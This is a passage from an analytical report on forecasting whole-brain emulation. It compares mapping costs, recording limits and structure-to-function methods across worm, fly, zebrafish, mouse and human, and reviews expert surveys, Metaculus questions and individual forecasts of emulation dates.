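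No finished map of that size appears to have come out by early December 2026. Google Research wrote in April that it and its partners had recently begun mapping a small section of mouse brain. In June, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *ConnectomeBench2* that proofreading still limited the pace of such work. They released 716,485 expert proofreading decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps, and trained a single program on all four species to correct tracing errors.

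The 2033 target is for the capacity to map a whole mouse brain, not for a finished map. The McGovern Institute reported in 2026 that researchers expect a mouse connectome to take another 10 to 15 years, which would mean 2036 to 2041. Even if BRAIN CONNECTS meets its 2028 target, more than 95% of the mouse brain will still be unscanned.

### A map, a simulation and an emulation

News reports could describe three quite different achievements as a complete digital mouse brain: a connectome, a mouse-sized simulation and an emulation.

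A mouse connectome would show that the mapping methods work on a whole mammalian brain. It would also give forecasters a real price to extrapolate from. Schons multiplies his mouse estimate by about 1,000 and gets around $100 billion for the first human map. But people could not proofread a human brain even at PATHFINDER's current speed, because the work would take roughly 8 to 12 million person-years if it scales with brain volume. A mouse map would therefore be much less encouraging about human mapping if it still required thousands of person-years of proofreading than if software had produced it with almost no human help.

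Wellcome's report says that to get the most from a complete map, researchers will also need maps of many smaller pieces of mouse brain, with activity recordings or molecular labels.

Researchers have already simulated a network the size of the mouse cortex. A simple model of all 70 million neurons in the mouse brain needs only one or two terabytes of memory, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The simulations show that computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle to emulating a mouse, and CerebroSim supports the same conclusion for a human brain. But they are not evidence that anyone can measure the right wiring or give the neurons the right properties, so another size record should barely change forecasts of when human brain emulation will come.

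A mouse emulation would be much stronger evidence about when human brain emulation will come than a worm, fish or fly emulation, because researchers would have to work out how most of the neurons behave without recording them, the same problem they would face with a human brain. Schons thinks the first convincing mouse emulation could cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, though he says the cost could be ten times higher and the date ten years later.

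He expects the first emulations to be generic, because modellers will have to combine data from many animals. This would matter more for a mouse than for a fly. If experience shapes the cortex, an emulation without any particular mouse's memories would leave out much of what makes the mouse worth emulating. A version of Kaufman's worm test would distinguish a generic emulation from one of a particular mouse. Experimenters could train some mice to lick a water spout when they see vertical stripes and others when they see horizontal ones, then check whether each emulation licks in response to the pattern its original had learned.

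As with the zebrafish, researchers could test the most doubtful step long before anyone can afford to map a whole mouse brain. They would map the same cubic millimetre of cortex in a second mouse, then use that map and what they had learned from the MICrONS data to predict recordings of the mouse's neural activity. They would have to supply the signals that enter this block of cortex from outside, because the map would not show where those signals came from. If the predictions were no better than those from a scrambled map, a mouse connectome would be much weaker evidence that a mouse emulation was close.

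## Whether success in one animal carries over to the next

Forecasters who work up from the worm to humans usually assume that each success makes the next one easier. This has mostly been true of mapping brains but not of recording their activity, because methods that can film most of a fish's brain cannot reach most of a mouse's.

The table shows what a $1 billion wiring map and a complete recording would require in three animals. It assumes 200 samples a second from each neuron, which Zanichelli and colleagues use as a ceiling. The last column compares the result with a million neurons filmed 20 times a second, Schons's figure for current optical recording.

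| Animal | Neurons | Price per neuron for a $1 billion map | Samples per second for a full recording | Multiple of today's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | $7,100 | 28 million | 1.4 |
| Mouse | 70 million | $14 | 14 billion | 700 |
| Human | 86 billion | $0.01 | 17 trillion | 860,000 |

### The price of a neuron

Mapping follows much the same steps in every animal. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, note that the fly's nervous system has 400 times as many neurons as the worm's and 7,000 times as many synapses. Yet the fly maps, like the worm map, took about a decade of sustained work, because microscopes and tracing software had improved so much. One part of the job gets easier in larger animals. Mouse neurons are thicker than fly neurons, so they can be imaged at lower resolution.

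Schons estimates that reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm map and costs about $100 for small animals now. That is a 165-fold fall in about 40 years, or a halving about every five years. For rodents, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 a neuron.

Mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain for $1 billion would require a total cost of about $14 per neuron, which Schons rounds to $10. Mapping a human brain for the same amount would require about one cent per neuron. If the cost per neuron kept halving at the historical pace, it would take about 33 years to fall from $1,000 to $14, and nearly 90 to fall to one cent.

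Progress on the mouse will probably be faster than the historical pace suggests. With current software, mapping a whole mouse brain would cost an estimated $1.2–1.9 billion, or $17–27 per neuron, which is within a factor of two of the target. At the same price per neuron, a human brain map would cost $1.5–2.3 trillion. The actual cost would probably be higher because a human neuron takes up about twice as much tissue as a mouse neuron.

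A human brain map also doesn't need to cost as little as one cent a neuron. Governments might pay $100 billion for a map, or $1.16 a neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues show costs falling towards about $1 a neuron by 2030. However, the finished projects on their chart are worms, flies and fish, so forecasters should be wary of applying the trend to mammals until someone has mapped a large piece of mammalian brain at a known price.

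### Why recording does not scale in the same way

Filming a million cells 20 times a second yields 20 million samples a second. That rate would have to rise 700-fold for a mouse and 860,000-fold for a human. One recording of a million mouse neurons ran at only two frames a second, and from that starting point both increases would have to be ten times larger.

The capacity to record brain data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At that pace, recording would reach the whole mouse brain in about 40 years and the whole human brain in about 85, but physical limits may stop the growth first.

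*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these limits. A brighter laser reaches further into tissue that scatters light, but it also heats the brain and damages cells. Electrodes can go deep, but they injure tissue as they enter, and an array usually records no more than 1,000 neurons. Covering a mouse brain would take at least 70,000 arrays, or about 160 per cubic millimetre.

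Mapping avoids these problems because the tissue is dead. Technicians can cut a brain into blocks and divide them among as many microscopes as they can afford, whereas a full recording has to capture the whole living brain at once. Kording and colleagues roughly estimate that a dollar bought about a hundred times as much image data in 2024 as in 2015, though not all the newer microscopes can resolve the finest branches. The amount of data from electrical recordings grew less than fourfold over a similar period.

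Schons writes that for any brain larger than about one cubic millimetre, researchers will have to find ways to make up for the neurons they can't record. The fish and fly brains are under a tenth of that size, while the mouse brain is more than 400 times that size. Even the Etruscan shrew's brain is about 80 times that size.

How much forecasters can infer from a fly or fish emulation depends on how it was built. If a team recorded nearly every neuron in a fly and adjusted its model to match the recordings, the result would be impressive, but nobody could repeat the method in a mouse. A team that set the fly model's values from anatomy and molecules alone would have made much more progress towards a mouse, even if its model were somewhat less accurate.

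### Learning function from structure

Zanichelli and colleagues' detail-first strategy, which would carry rules learned in small animals over to larger brains, is meant to get around the limits on recording. Kording and colleagues propose a version that works roughly like this:

1. Experimenters stimulate neurons in living tissue and measure how individual synapses and cells respond. They repeat the measurements with drugs or genetic changes that alter particular channels and receptors.
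2. They preserve the same tissue and image its wiring, the shapes of its cells and the molecules at its synapses.
3. They train a program to predict the measurements from the images. For each synapse or stretch of neuron, the program gives a range of likely values, because dead tissue cannot show everything that affects a living cell.
4. They apply the program to tissue that nobody has recorded, and put the predicted values into a simulation.

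Slow recording need not delay the program, which has to learn how each type of synapse and cell behaves rather than how every circuit behaves. There are far fewer types than neurons. Kording and colleagues think useful results would require paired measurements across hundreds of types and states, and nobody has yet assembled such a dataset.

Neuroscientists have argued for years about how much a brain's structure reveals about its function. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* recounts a public debate in 2012 between Sebastian Seung and J. Anthony Movshon. Seung thought that a full wiring map could show how the brain computes. Movshon replied that knowing every connection would still not explain how the brain turns electrical signals into thought and behaviour.

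Seung has since made a good case for his side. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024), he studied three types of fly neuron called Dm3 and three called TmY, whose function nobody knew. He predicted from the wiring alone that they detect the orientation of edges, which a fly needs for seeing shapes. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings from living flies later confirmed the prediction for the Dm3 cells. *Linking structure and function* (2025), a comment in Nature Methods, concludes that fly maps already show researchers can predict function from structure.

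In a broader test, Currier and Clandinin (2025, *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*) recorded the visual responses of 91 types of fly neuron and compared them with predictions from the connectome. The predictions were accurate for a cell's preferred orientation but surprisingly poor for how much of the scene it responds to. Many models assume that a larger neuron responds to a larger area, but this was not true in the flies. Clandinin told The Transmitter that such models may provide a "sketch" of what a region does but are not useful at a finer resolution.

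Emulation needs the finer resolution. Seung's prediction was also made easier by the regular grid of the fly's eye, where a neuron's position and shape reveal a lot about what it responds to. Most of the mammalian cortex is laid out less regularly.

Connections in the mouse cortex do follow some rules. Andreas Tolias and others studied the mapped cubic millimetre of visual cortex and found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect, both within and between layers and areas (2025 paper; abstract reproduced in Carboncopies, 2025). Currier and Clandinin found something related in the fly, where a neuron's strong inputs resemble one another more than expected by chance. These could be signs of a common principle, but a tendency for similar cells to connect is much too imprecise to set the values in a model.

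Zebrafish research also gives a reason not to rely on molecules alone. In *Transcriptomic neuron types vary topographically in function and morphology*, Shainer, Kappel and colleagues (2025) sorted neurons in a visual area of the fish's brain by which genes were active in them. Neurons of the same molecular type differed in function and shape depending on where they were. A program that used only molecular data would miss these differences, though one that also used position and wiring might not.

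### How far partial recordings could help

Modellers of the mouse brain can record some of its neurons. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how many they would need to record to predict the activity of the rest. They built an artificial "teacher" network to stand in for the brain, and a "student" network with the same wiring but unknown properties for each neuron. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the others.

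The student predicted them well above chance when it had the wiring, but failed without it. The number of neurons that had to be recorded depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, meaning the number of independent patterns needed to describe it, and not on the network's size. If a million neurons produced only mixtures of 20 patterns, modellers might need to record few more neurons than they would in a network of a thousand that did the same.

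This is perhaps the best theoretical reason to expect success in small brains to carry over to large ones. If mouse activity is only a few times more complex than fly activity, recording a small share of the mouse's neurons could be enough, even though the brain is 500 times larger. But the theory doesn't specify how complex mouse activity is. The student also had a perfect map and the right kind of equations for every neuron, which no modeller of a real brain has.

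### What would show that the rule carries over

Kording and colleagues want the field to agree on tests and publish them before anyone announces results. They propose tests at three scales, each using interventions that the program did not see in training:

| Scale | What the program predicts | Example of a new intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | size and timing of the voltage change in the receiving cell | a drug that changes how much transmitter the synapse releases |
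| Cell | how fast the cell fires for a given input | a drug that alters its ion channels |
| Circuit | changes in the activity of many neurons | switching on some of them with light |

Success on all three in one species would show only that the rule works in that species, and Kording and colleagues say it is unclear whether the rule would work in another. They worry most about the cortex, where neurons of the same kind vary a lot and may compensate for one another's differences. They also don't know how small errors at each synapse would add up across a large circuit.

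Researchers could test whether success carries over before they have a map of the mouse brain. They could train an emulation program on flies, apply it unchanged to a larval zebrafish, and compare its predictions with recordings, which they can make in both animals. The program would have to beat a version with scrambled wiring and one that gave every neuron the average values for the fish. If it needed a few corrections, such as one overall adjustment to synapse strength, researchers could probably make the same corrections in a mouse from partial recordings, but if it needed thousands of new values, they would have learned little about the mouse from the fly.

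The record so far suggests that some correction will be needed. The Berkeley fly model had a single tuned value for synapse strength, and even that did not carry over cleanly from one fly's map to another's. Lappalainen and colleagues set their visual model's unknown values by training it to detect motion. Kording and colleagues point out that the values may need refitting for a different task. Training on a task also works only where modellers know what a circuit is for, and nobody could say that for much of the mouse cortex.

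### Computing

A fly-sized model fits on a single graphics processor. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a simple model of the mouse brain needs about 100 trillion calculations a second, which one top chip of 2025 could perform. But the model needs one to two terabytes of memory and that chip has 288 gigabytes, so modellers would need four to seven chips to store it.

Moving data is the next difficulty. When a neuron spikes, the computer has to look up the strength of each of its synapses, of which there may be thousands, but does little arithmetic with each one. Processors therefore spend most of their time waiting for data. The wait grows when the model runs on many chips, because the chips have to send one another every spike. According to Schons, this was the main reason Fudan University's human-sized simulation ran so slowly.

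A fly emulation on one chip would reveal nothing about data traffic between thousands of chips. But engineers can work on that problem with made-up wiring, as several teams already have, so the animal milestones matter less for progress in computing than for progress in recording or modelling.

### Hayworth, Larson and the order of the animals

Ken Hayworth and Stephen Larson disagreed early on, in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, about whether the smallest brain should come first. Hayworth argued that a piece of mammalian brain might be easier to emulate than the worm, and based his argument on the retina, the sheet of neurons at the back of the eye. He said researchers already had quite good models of the retina and could often tell from a retinal synapse's appearance whether it excites or inhibits, which they could not do for many worm synapses.

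Larson replied that the retina had no connectome at the time and that biologists still disagreed about its cell types, whereas every worm neuron had a name. Experiments were also much cheaper in worms. Making a mutant mouse took months, while researchers could switch off a gene in a worm through what they fed it.

Fifteen years later, Hayworth seems right that brain size is a poor guide to the order in which animals will be emulated. Nobody has emulated the worm, and the Berkeley model's perturbation tests have put the fly ahead of it. His point about synapses helps explain why. Modellers can guess from microscope images whether a fly synapse excites or inhibits, but the worm's many exceptions still make this difficult.

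But the fly is not a mammal, and work on it succeeded largely because its neurons are well catalogued and its genetic tools are convenient, the same advantages Larson claimed for the worm. Larson's worry that the inputs and outputs of mammalian tissue would be hard to identify has also proved justified, since many of the axons that feed the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex begin outside it.

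The retina avoids much of that difficulty, because its input is light and its output is spikes along the optic nerve. Kording and colleagues call it a strong candidate for the first real test of their approach, and say that if the approach can't work there, "the program fails". They also suggest testing the approach on the worm. So in 2026 Hayworth's favourite was still a proposal, and the original dispute remains unsettled.

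For forecasters, the fly's lead over the worm matters more than who was right. Researchers built the fly model without a working worm model, so the worm was not a necessary step toward the fly. The fly and the mouse are more closely linked, because the plan for the mouse depends on a rule learned in smaller animals. But a team could instead learn that rule from mammalian retina or slices of cortex, without studying whole small animals first.

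### Whether the gaps between milestones will shrink

The first worm map and the first whole fly brain map came out 38 years apart, but for much of that time hardly anyone was trying to map a whole fly brain. It would therefore be a mistake to assume the same interval for each further step and forecast a mouse map in 2062 and a human one in 2100.

Work on different animals also overlaps in time. The US programme for mapping the mouse brain started in 2023, before the fly brain map was formally published. If teams work on several animals at once, the interval between two successes can be much shorter than the time either one took.

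More money could shorten it further. Zanichelli and colleagues put worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years, so a $1 billion mouse project would equal two years of that funding. The aligned zebrafish dataset has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons thinks an industrial effort to record and map several small brains would cost about $100 million, or about ten times as much as the zebrafish dataset. Funders might pay for that effort, and then for a mouse project, if an early emulation persuaded them that the approach worked.

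AI is already speeding up some of the analysis, such as proposing functions for thousands of cell types, which would take people a very long time. Yin and Cardona (2026), in *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs*, used language models to collect published findings on 411 types of fly neuron and combined these with the wiring map to suggest what each of the roughly 9,000 types in the brain does. For a visual neuron called LoVPN, the model suggested that it responds to objects mainly when there is little input from smell and other senses. A laboratory study released after the language model came out found that LoVPN responds more to light when a fly has lost its antennae. Yin and Cardona found only one such study to check against, and a verbal description is still far from the numerical values a simulation needs.

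Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much. Brain emulation requires people to handle tissue, wait for chemical reactions and run expensive machines, often in a fixed order. The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the time left is

T = T₀ × (1 − p + p/s).

Suppose a mouse project would take ten years, with half of that time spent on analysis. Making the analysis 100 times faster would cut the total to just over five years, and no further improvement in analysis could bring it below five. Larger savings would require faster laboratory work or fewer experiments.

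A rough estimate published in 2026 makes much more optimistic assumptions about both. It concerns a world with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than people at research, and enough money to run the physical work on a huge scale:

| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules by which neurons behave and change | 3–12 months | laboratory-grown neurons need 1–3 months to mature |
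| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months | each attempt takes weeks to months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | preparing and imaging the tissue |

Together the steps take 7 to 20 months. On this schedule, a successful mouse emulation would come only a few months before the scan of a human brain was finished, so it would give almost no warning of human emulation.

Much has to go right for the schedule to hold. By the same estimate, scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and scanning it in three months would take about four times as many. The schedule leaves time for only one or two rounds of corrections on mice. If the team needed 30 rounds of two months each, testing on mice would take five years. Some failures would also be slow to appear, since checking whether an emulated mouse remembers something for a month requires watching real mice for a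 month.

Schons and the 2026 estimate agree that chemistry and biology set a minimum time for each attempt. They disagree mostly about how much of the remaining time AI can remove and how many attempts researchers will need. Nobody can know the number of attempts before someone has tried a mouse. Even if AI shortened every interval, researchers would probably still emulate a mouse before a human, because scanning destroys the brain. A team that later discovered it had failed to stain an important molecule could not scan the same person again.

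## The dates forecasters give for each animal

Most people who forecast brain emulation expect a mouse brain to be emulated before a human brain, but their estimates of the gap between the two differ by decades. Anyone who gives dates for several animals also implies how long the gaps between them will be. To predict one animal's date from another's, a forecaster has to know how long the gap is and whether it would stay the same if the first emulation came early or late.

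### What 312 neuroscientists expected

For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Most questions were about how brains store memories, but one section was about when brain emulation would come.

The surveyors wrote to researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and to people with abstracts in the programme of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They offered the engram researchers $75 and the COSYNE group $20. From 4,103 working addresses they got 312 replies (7.6%), and 230 people finished the survey, only 25 of them engram researchers. The questions about dates came in the fifth of six sections, so probably closer to 230 than to 312 people answered them.

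The survey defined an emulation strictly, as a digital brain that copies the original's causal structure so closely that nobody could tell their responses apart. It then asked by which year an emulation of at least one worm, mouse and human would have existed. For each species, respondents chose the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident. The median answers were:

| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
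|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These figures show how unsure a typical respondent was, not how much respondents disagreed. They disagreed a great deal on a related question, the chance that a well-preserved brain would retain enough information to decode some memories. Many answered around 10% and many others around 75%, with a median of 41%. In the comments, some described their survey answers as "wild speculation".

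Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues report no notable effect of background or expertise, apart from a small negative correlation between expertise in memory and belief that a preserved brain could be emulated. But their detailed comparisons concern memory and preservation, not dates. Engram researchers gave a median 30% chance that a preserved brain would retain decodable memories, while the COSYNE group gave 50%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few engram researchers, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

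The dates are hard to reconcile with another result. Respondents estimated the chance that someone with a complete structural map of an animal's brain and detailed recordings from its cells could, even in theory, build an emulation with the animal's long-term memories. The median answer was 62%. Yet the median respondent was 90% confident that a human emulation would exist by 2200, and a person's confidence that emulation will happen should not exceed their confidence that it is possible. Some respondents may have had other methods in mind, and the two medians need not describe the same people. But many probably answered the question about dates as if emulation were possible, so it is safest to read the dates as applying only if it is.

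### Gaps of 20 and 60 years

The median date for a mouse emulation is 20 years after the median date for a worm, and the median date for a human emulation is 60 years after that for a mouse. Both gaps are approximate because respondents had to choose from a list. The list offered one year per decade up to 2095, and after that only 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never", so someone who expected a human emulation in 2112 would have had to choose 2125.

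If all the forecasters rounded to the nearest option, the human median of 2125 could stand for any year from 2110 to 2137, and the mouse median of 2065 for any year from 2060 to 2070. The gap between mouse and human could therefore be anywhere from 40 to 77 years, and the gap between worm and mouse anywhere from 10 to 30 years.

The median dates for mouse and human are further apart than those for worm and mouse, even though the increase in neurons is much smaller. A mouse has about 230,000 times as many neurons as a worm, while a human has only about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. That works out to roughly four years for each tenfold increase in neurons from worm to mouse, and 19 years for each tenfold increase from mouse to human.

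The survey had no question about respondents' reasons. They may have thought worm emulation is late mainly because few people work on it, in which case much of the work on the mouse could go on at the same time. They may also have been thinking of experiments researchers can do on mice but not on people, such as engineering neurons to respond to light.

The gaps between the dates grow from 10 and 30 years at 10% confidence to 40 and 105 years at 90%. The survey left out the zebrafish and the fly, so it has no date for the sort of brain researchers are now closest to emulating.

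### Several forecasts about one worm

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 33% chance that someone would upload a worm before 2030 in a way that satisfied top computational neuroscientists. That forecast came from 115 people, and was up from 30% in December 2024, when 112 people had answered. These forecasters are much more hopeful than the neuroscientists in the survey, whose median respondent was only 10% confident of a worm emulation by 2035.

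A second question asks when a model will reproduce the worm's full range of behaviour with at least 90% accuracy. In October 2025 the median moved between 2059 and 2063 while the number of forecasters stayed at ten, with a range from 2044 to after 2075. By August 2026 there were 14 forecasters, and the estimate on Metaculus was 2050. With so few forecasters, the 13-year drop from 2063 to 2050 is weak evidence of progress in worm research.

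The remaining two questions came from a tournament. According to *Metaculus announces forecasting tournament to evaluate*, it was meant to help allocate $50 million among proposals for new research organisations, with advice from professional forecasters and 25 subject experts. One proposal was Kording's worm project. On Metaculus, 16 forecasters gave a 25% chance, with a range of 20% to 33%, that if the project received funding by 2025, a model would predict before 2031 what every neuron does when one is stimulated. Fifteen forecasters gave an 80% chance of a tool that could disturb neurons while recording from all of them.

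If the model could only come after the tool, these figures imply a 31% chance of the model once the tool exists. But the question about the model closed in December 2023, and no one appears to have funded the project, so the 25% applies to a situation that did not occur.

Some of the spread comes from how the questions were worded. A model can satisfy a panel of experts without reproducing 90% of everything a worm does, so forecasters who expect lenient judges will give an earlier date. This may also explain why one group gave a higher chance of satisfying experts by 2030, without guaranteed funding, than another group gave of predicting every neuron by 2031 with a dedicated project. That ordering would make little sense if experts insisted on a model that predicts every neuron. Either the forecasters expected experts to accept a less complete model, or the two groups, who answered almost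 two years apart, disagreed.

### Metaculus on large brains

A question's wording may matter just as much for forecasts about maps. A 2021 question on Metaculus asks whether researchers will map and publish an "exascale" amount of brain wiring by June 2031. In October 2025, 27 forecasters put the chance at 58%. "Exascale" presumably means an exabyte (a million terabytes), which is about the size of the images of a whole mouse brain. That would make the forecast surprisingly early, since the American mapping programme aims only to have the infrastructure for a whole mouse map by 2033. The forecasters may have had in mind publishing images with automatic tracing, which would be much easier than publishing a proofread map. A related question about milestones in mapping a mouse brain had only five forecasters.

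In October 2025, 173 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) together put the date for humans at November 2073, with a range of 2042 to 2207. November 2073 is about 50 years earlier than the neuroscientists' median.

Expectations about AI may account for some of that difference. In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016), 434 forecasters put the chance at 1%. Nearly all of them seem to expect other software to reach human-level intelligence first, and some may expect this AI to speed up neuroscience. The neuroscientists, whose survey was mostly about memory, may have given AI less thought.

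The Metaculus dates are 2050 for the worm and 2073 for the human, which are 23 years apart, compared with 80 in the survey. But nobody has forecast that 23-year gap, since 14 people produced one date and 173 the other, using different tests.

### Schons's chain of conditions

Schons is unusual in making his later dates depend on an earlier success. His 2026 essay has three steps:

1. Researchers could build a well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, most likely a zebrafish's, within three to eight years. That means between about 2029 and 2034.
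2. If they succeed, the first convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s.
3. The first human emulation could then follow by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars.

He bases the first step on dozens of conversations with experts and on guesses from technological trends. He calls the budgets and dates for the other two "optimistic", and says the mouse could easily take ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more. A human emulation might therefore come as late as the 2090s. All his error ranges run towards later dates and higher costs, so his dates are closer to the early end of what he thinks plausible than to the middle.

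The schedule leaves little time between steps. If the small emulation arrived in 2034, researchers would have about five years to finish a mouse before the 2030s ended, and Wellcome allowed five years just to image a mouse brain. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons extrapolates that the first human wiring map would cost around $100 billion, more than he allows here for the whole human emulation. His late-2040s date therefore seems to require mapping to become cheaper than he extrapolates, unless the budget turns out to be ten times larger, as he says it might.

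People who quote the late 2040s usually drop the condition. Schons does not put a probability on any step, but made-up ones show why the condition matters. Suppose the chance of a small emulation by 2034 is 60%, the chance of a mouse by 2039 after that is 50%, and the chance of a human by 2049 after that is also 50%. The chance that all three happen on time is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

So each step can have at least a 50% chance while the whole schedule has only a 15% chance. The chance of a human emulation by 2049 would be somewhat higher, since a late mouse emulation would not rule it out.

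Schons and the neuroscientists disagree most about the gap between mouse and human emulation, which he puts at roughly 10 to 20 years and they put at 60. Even his late-2040s date for a human emulation comes more than 25 years before the median neuroscientist is 10% confident of one. However, the survey asked about a copy that nobody could tell from its original, while Schons expects the first emulations to be generic and treats copying a particular person as a further, more speculative step. The neuroscientists also answered before Google released PATHFINDER, which greatly reduces the human proofreading a wiring map needs.

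*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* largely agrees with Schons's dates at present levels of investment, but this adds little evidence because the post relies mainly on the report Schons wrote with Zanichelli and others. The post describes his end point as a brain whose connections no longer change, though Schons lists plasticity among the things an emulation must include.

### What companies say they will do

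Eon Systems has a much earlier target. According to The Decoder, the company planned in March 2026 to emulate a mouse brain within two years, and its long-term goal was to emulate a human brain. Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* called the timeline ambitious, "to put it mildly".

Eon's target date for emulating a mouse brain is early 2028. The American mapping programme aims to have scanned about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by the end of that year, so Eon will have no complete wiring diagram to emulate unless it maps the rest itself. It could still run a model with 70 million neurons and statistically generated connections, since a Japanese and American team has already done something similar for the mouse cortex. Eon called its fly an uploaded animal and might call that model an emulation too, so forecasters should decide now what would count.

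An even bolder company forecast came from a workshop in May 2023, where Robert McIntyre of the brain preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, according to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). He thought a team could scan every synapse in a year for under $100 million, about a thousandth of what Schons now expects the first human map to cost. He wanted experiments on simpler brains first, so those would also have to be done within the five years.

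Both dates are better read as plans than as forecasts. Companies have reasons to announce dates that attract staff and investors, and neither company has published a probability of meeting its date.

### Forecasts without animals

A forecaster can also leave the animals out and estimate when each necessary technology will be ready. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, did this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws uncertain quantities at random many times and counts the outcomes. In each run, human emulation arrives when the last of three things does:

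T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

For hardware, the program randomly picks the level of detail the emulation needs and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, then finds the year when that budget buys enough computing. For scanning and for learning how to turn a scan into a working model, it randomly picks a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning begins. Scanning then takes about ten years, give or take ten. The time needed to learn how to build the model varies much more, with a spread of 30 years.

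Across 100,000 runs of Sandberg's model, the median date for emulation was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. These figures leave out the 20% of runs in which computers never became powerful enough. Counting those runs as failures lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40%, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the early 2070s. Sandberg warns against treating the 20% as a serious estimate and describes the model's inputs as largely his own guesses.

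His results depend heavily on those guesses. When he used a different historical dataset for the price of computing, the median arrival date moved only from 2064 to 2059, but the chance of arrival before 2040 rose from 2.4% to 10%. The share of runs in which computers never became powerful enough also rose, from 20% to 51%, so the chance of human emulation stays below 50% when those runs are counted.

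The model doesn't include animals, but it helps explain when emulating them would be a useful sign. Hardware arrived last in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If hardware is the last obstacle, researchers will be able to emulate small animals well before they can afford a computer that can emulate a human brain, so society will have ample warning. If neuroscience is the last obstacle, a breakthrough could come suddenly after years of little apparent progress.

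Hardware now looks less likely to be the last requirement for human brain emulation to be met. Feng and colleagues have simulated as many neurons and synapses as a human brain has, but they used simple model neurons, and a much more detailed emulation could still need computers that do not exist. If simple neurons turn out to be enough, Sandberg's reasoning implies that the animal milestones will give less warning than his 2014 figures suggest.

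*Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends in related fields* (Igarashi, 2025) extrapolates trends in supercomputers, cell classification, wiring maps and activity recording. Igarashi expects a cell-level simulation of a whole mouse brain around 2034, a marmoset brain around 2044 and a human brain probably later than that. These dates are for simulations, so they should not be averaged with the other forecasts. Igarashi was on the team that simulated the mouse cortex in 2025, GeekWire reported. Feng and colleagues have already run a simulation that matches the human brain in size alone, almost two decades before his date for a human simulation.

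Recording is forecast to take the longest. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) extrapolated past growth and estimated that recording every neuron in a mouse brain was between 20 and 100 years away, or between about 2041 and 2121. Schons expects a mouse emulation before then, which is possible only if modellers can infer most of the activity from structure, as he proposes. Anyone who doubts they can has reason to expect a mouse emulation much later.

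### How the forecasts link one animal to the next

| Source | Worm | Mouse | Human | Who produced the dates | Link between animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2045 | 2065 | 2125 | about 230 neuroscientists | same people, separate dates |
| Metaculus | 2050 | – | 2073 | 14 people for the worm, 173 for the human | separate questions |
| Schons | – | 2030s | late 2040s | one person, after talks with over 50 researchers | both dates assume a small brain first |
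| Sandberg | – | – | 2064 | one person's model | no animals |
| Igarashi | – | 2034 | after 2044 | one person's reading of trends | same trends, larger brains |
| Eon Systems | – | 2028 | no date | a company | none stated |

The forecasts in the table are less independent than they look. In his essay, Schons thanks Sandberg, Michael Andregg (Eon's chief executive) and Andrew McKenzie (a co-author of the survey), and Sandberg chaired the 2023 workshop where Andregg and McIntyre spoke. People in such a small field read one another's estimates, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

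Only Schons and the post that agrees with him treat success in one animal as a condition for the next. Neither gives the probability of a human emulation if the small-animal one fails to arrive by 2034. The survey's respondents dated all three animals, so its data could show whether people who expect an early mouse emulation also expect an early human one. But such a correlation could mean only that some people are more optimistic about everything.

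In a better survey, each person would give two dates for human brain emulation, one assuming that someone emulates a mouse brain by 2045 and one assuming that nobody does. The difference between the two dates would show how much that person's forecast depends on mouse brain emulation.

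## How a missed or reached milestone should change a forecast

In 2011 Dalrymple and Kaufman each forecast when someone would emulate the worm. Both dates have passed without an emulation. Kaufman took the delay as a reason to expect human brain emulation later. Others replied that the delay was weak evidence because hardly anyone had worked on the worm. Assigning explicit probabilities to the two arguments shows how much weight each deserves.

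### Dalrymple's two deadlines

Dalrymple made his forecast on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on Kaufman's first post about the worm. When a reader asked for testable predictions, he gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist on 8 June 2014, and a 99.8% chance that one would exist on 1 January 2020.

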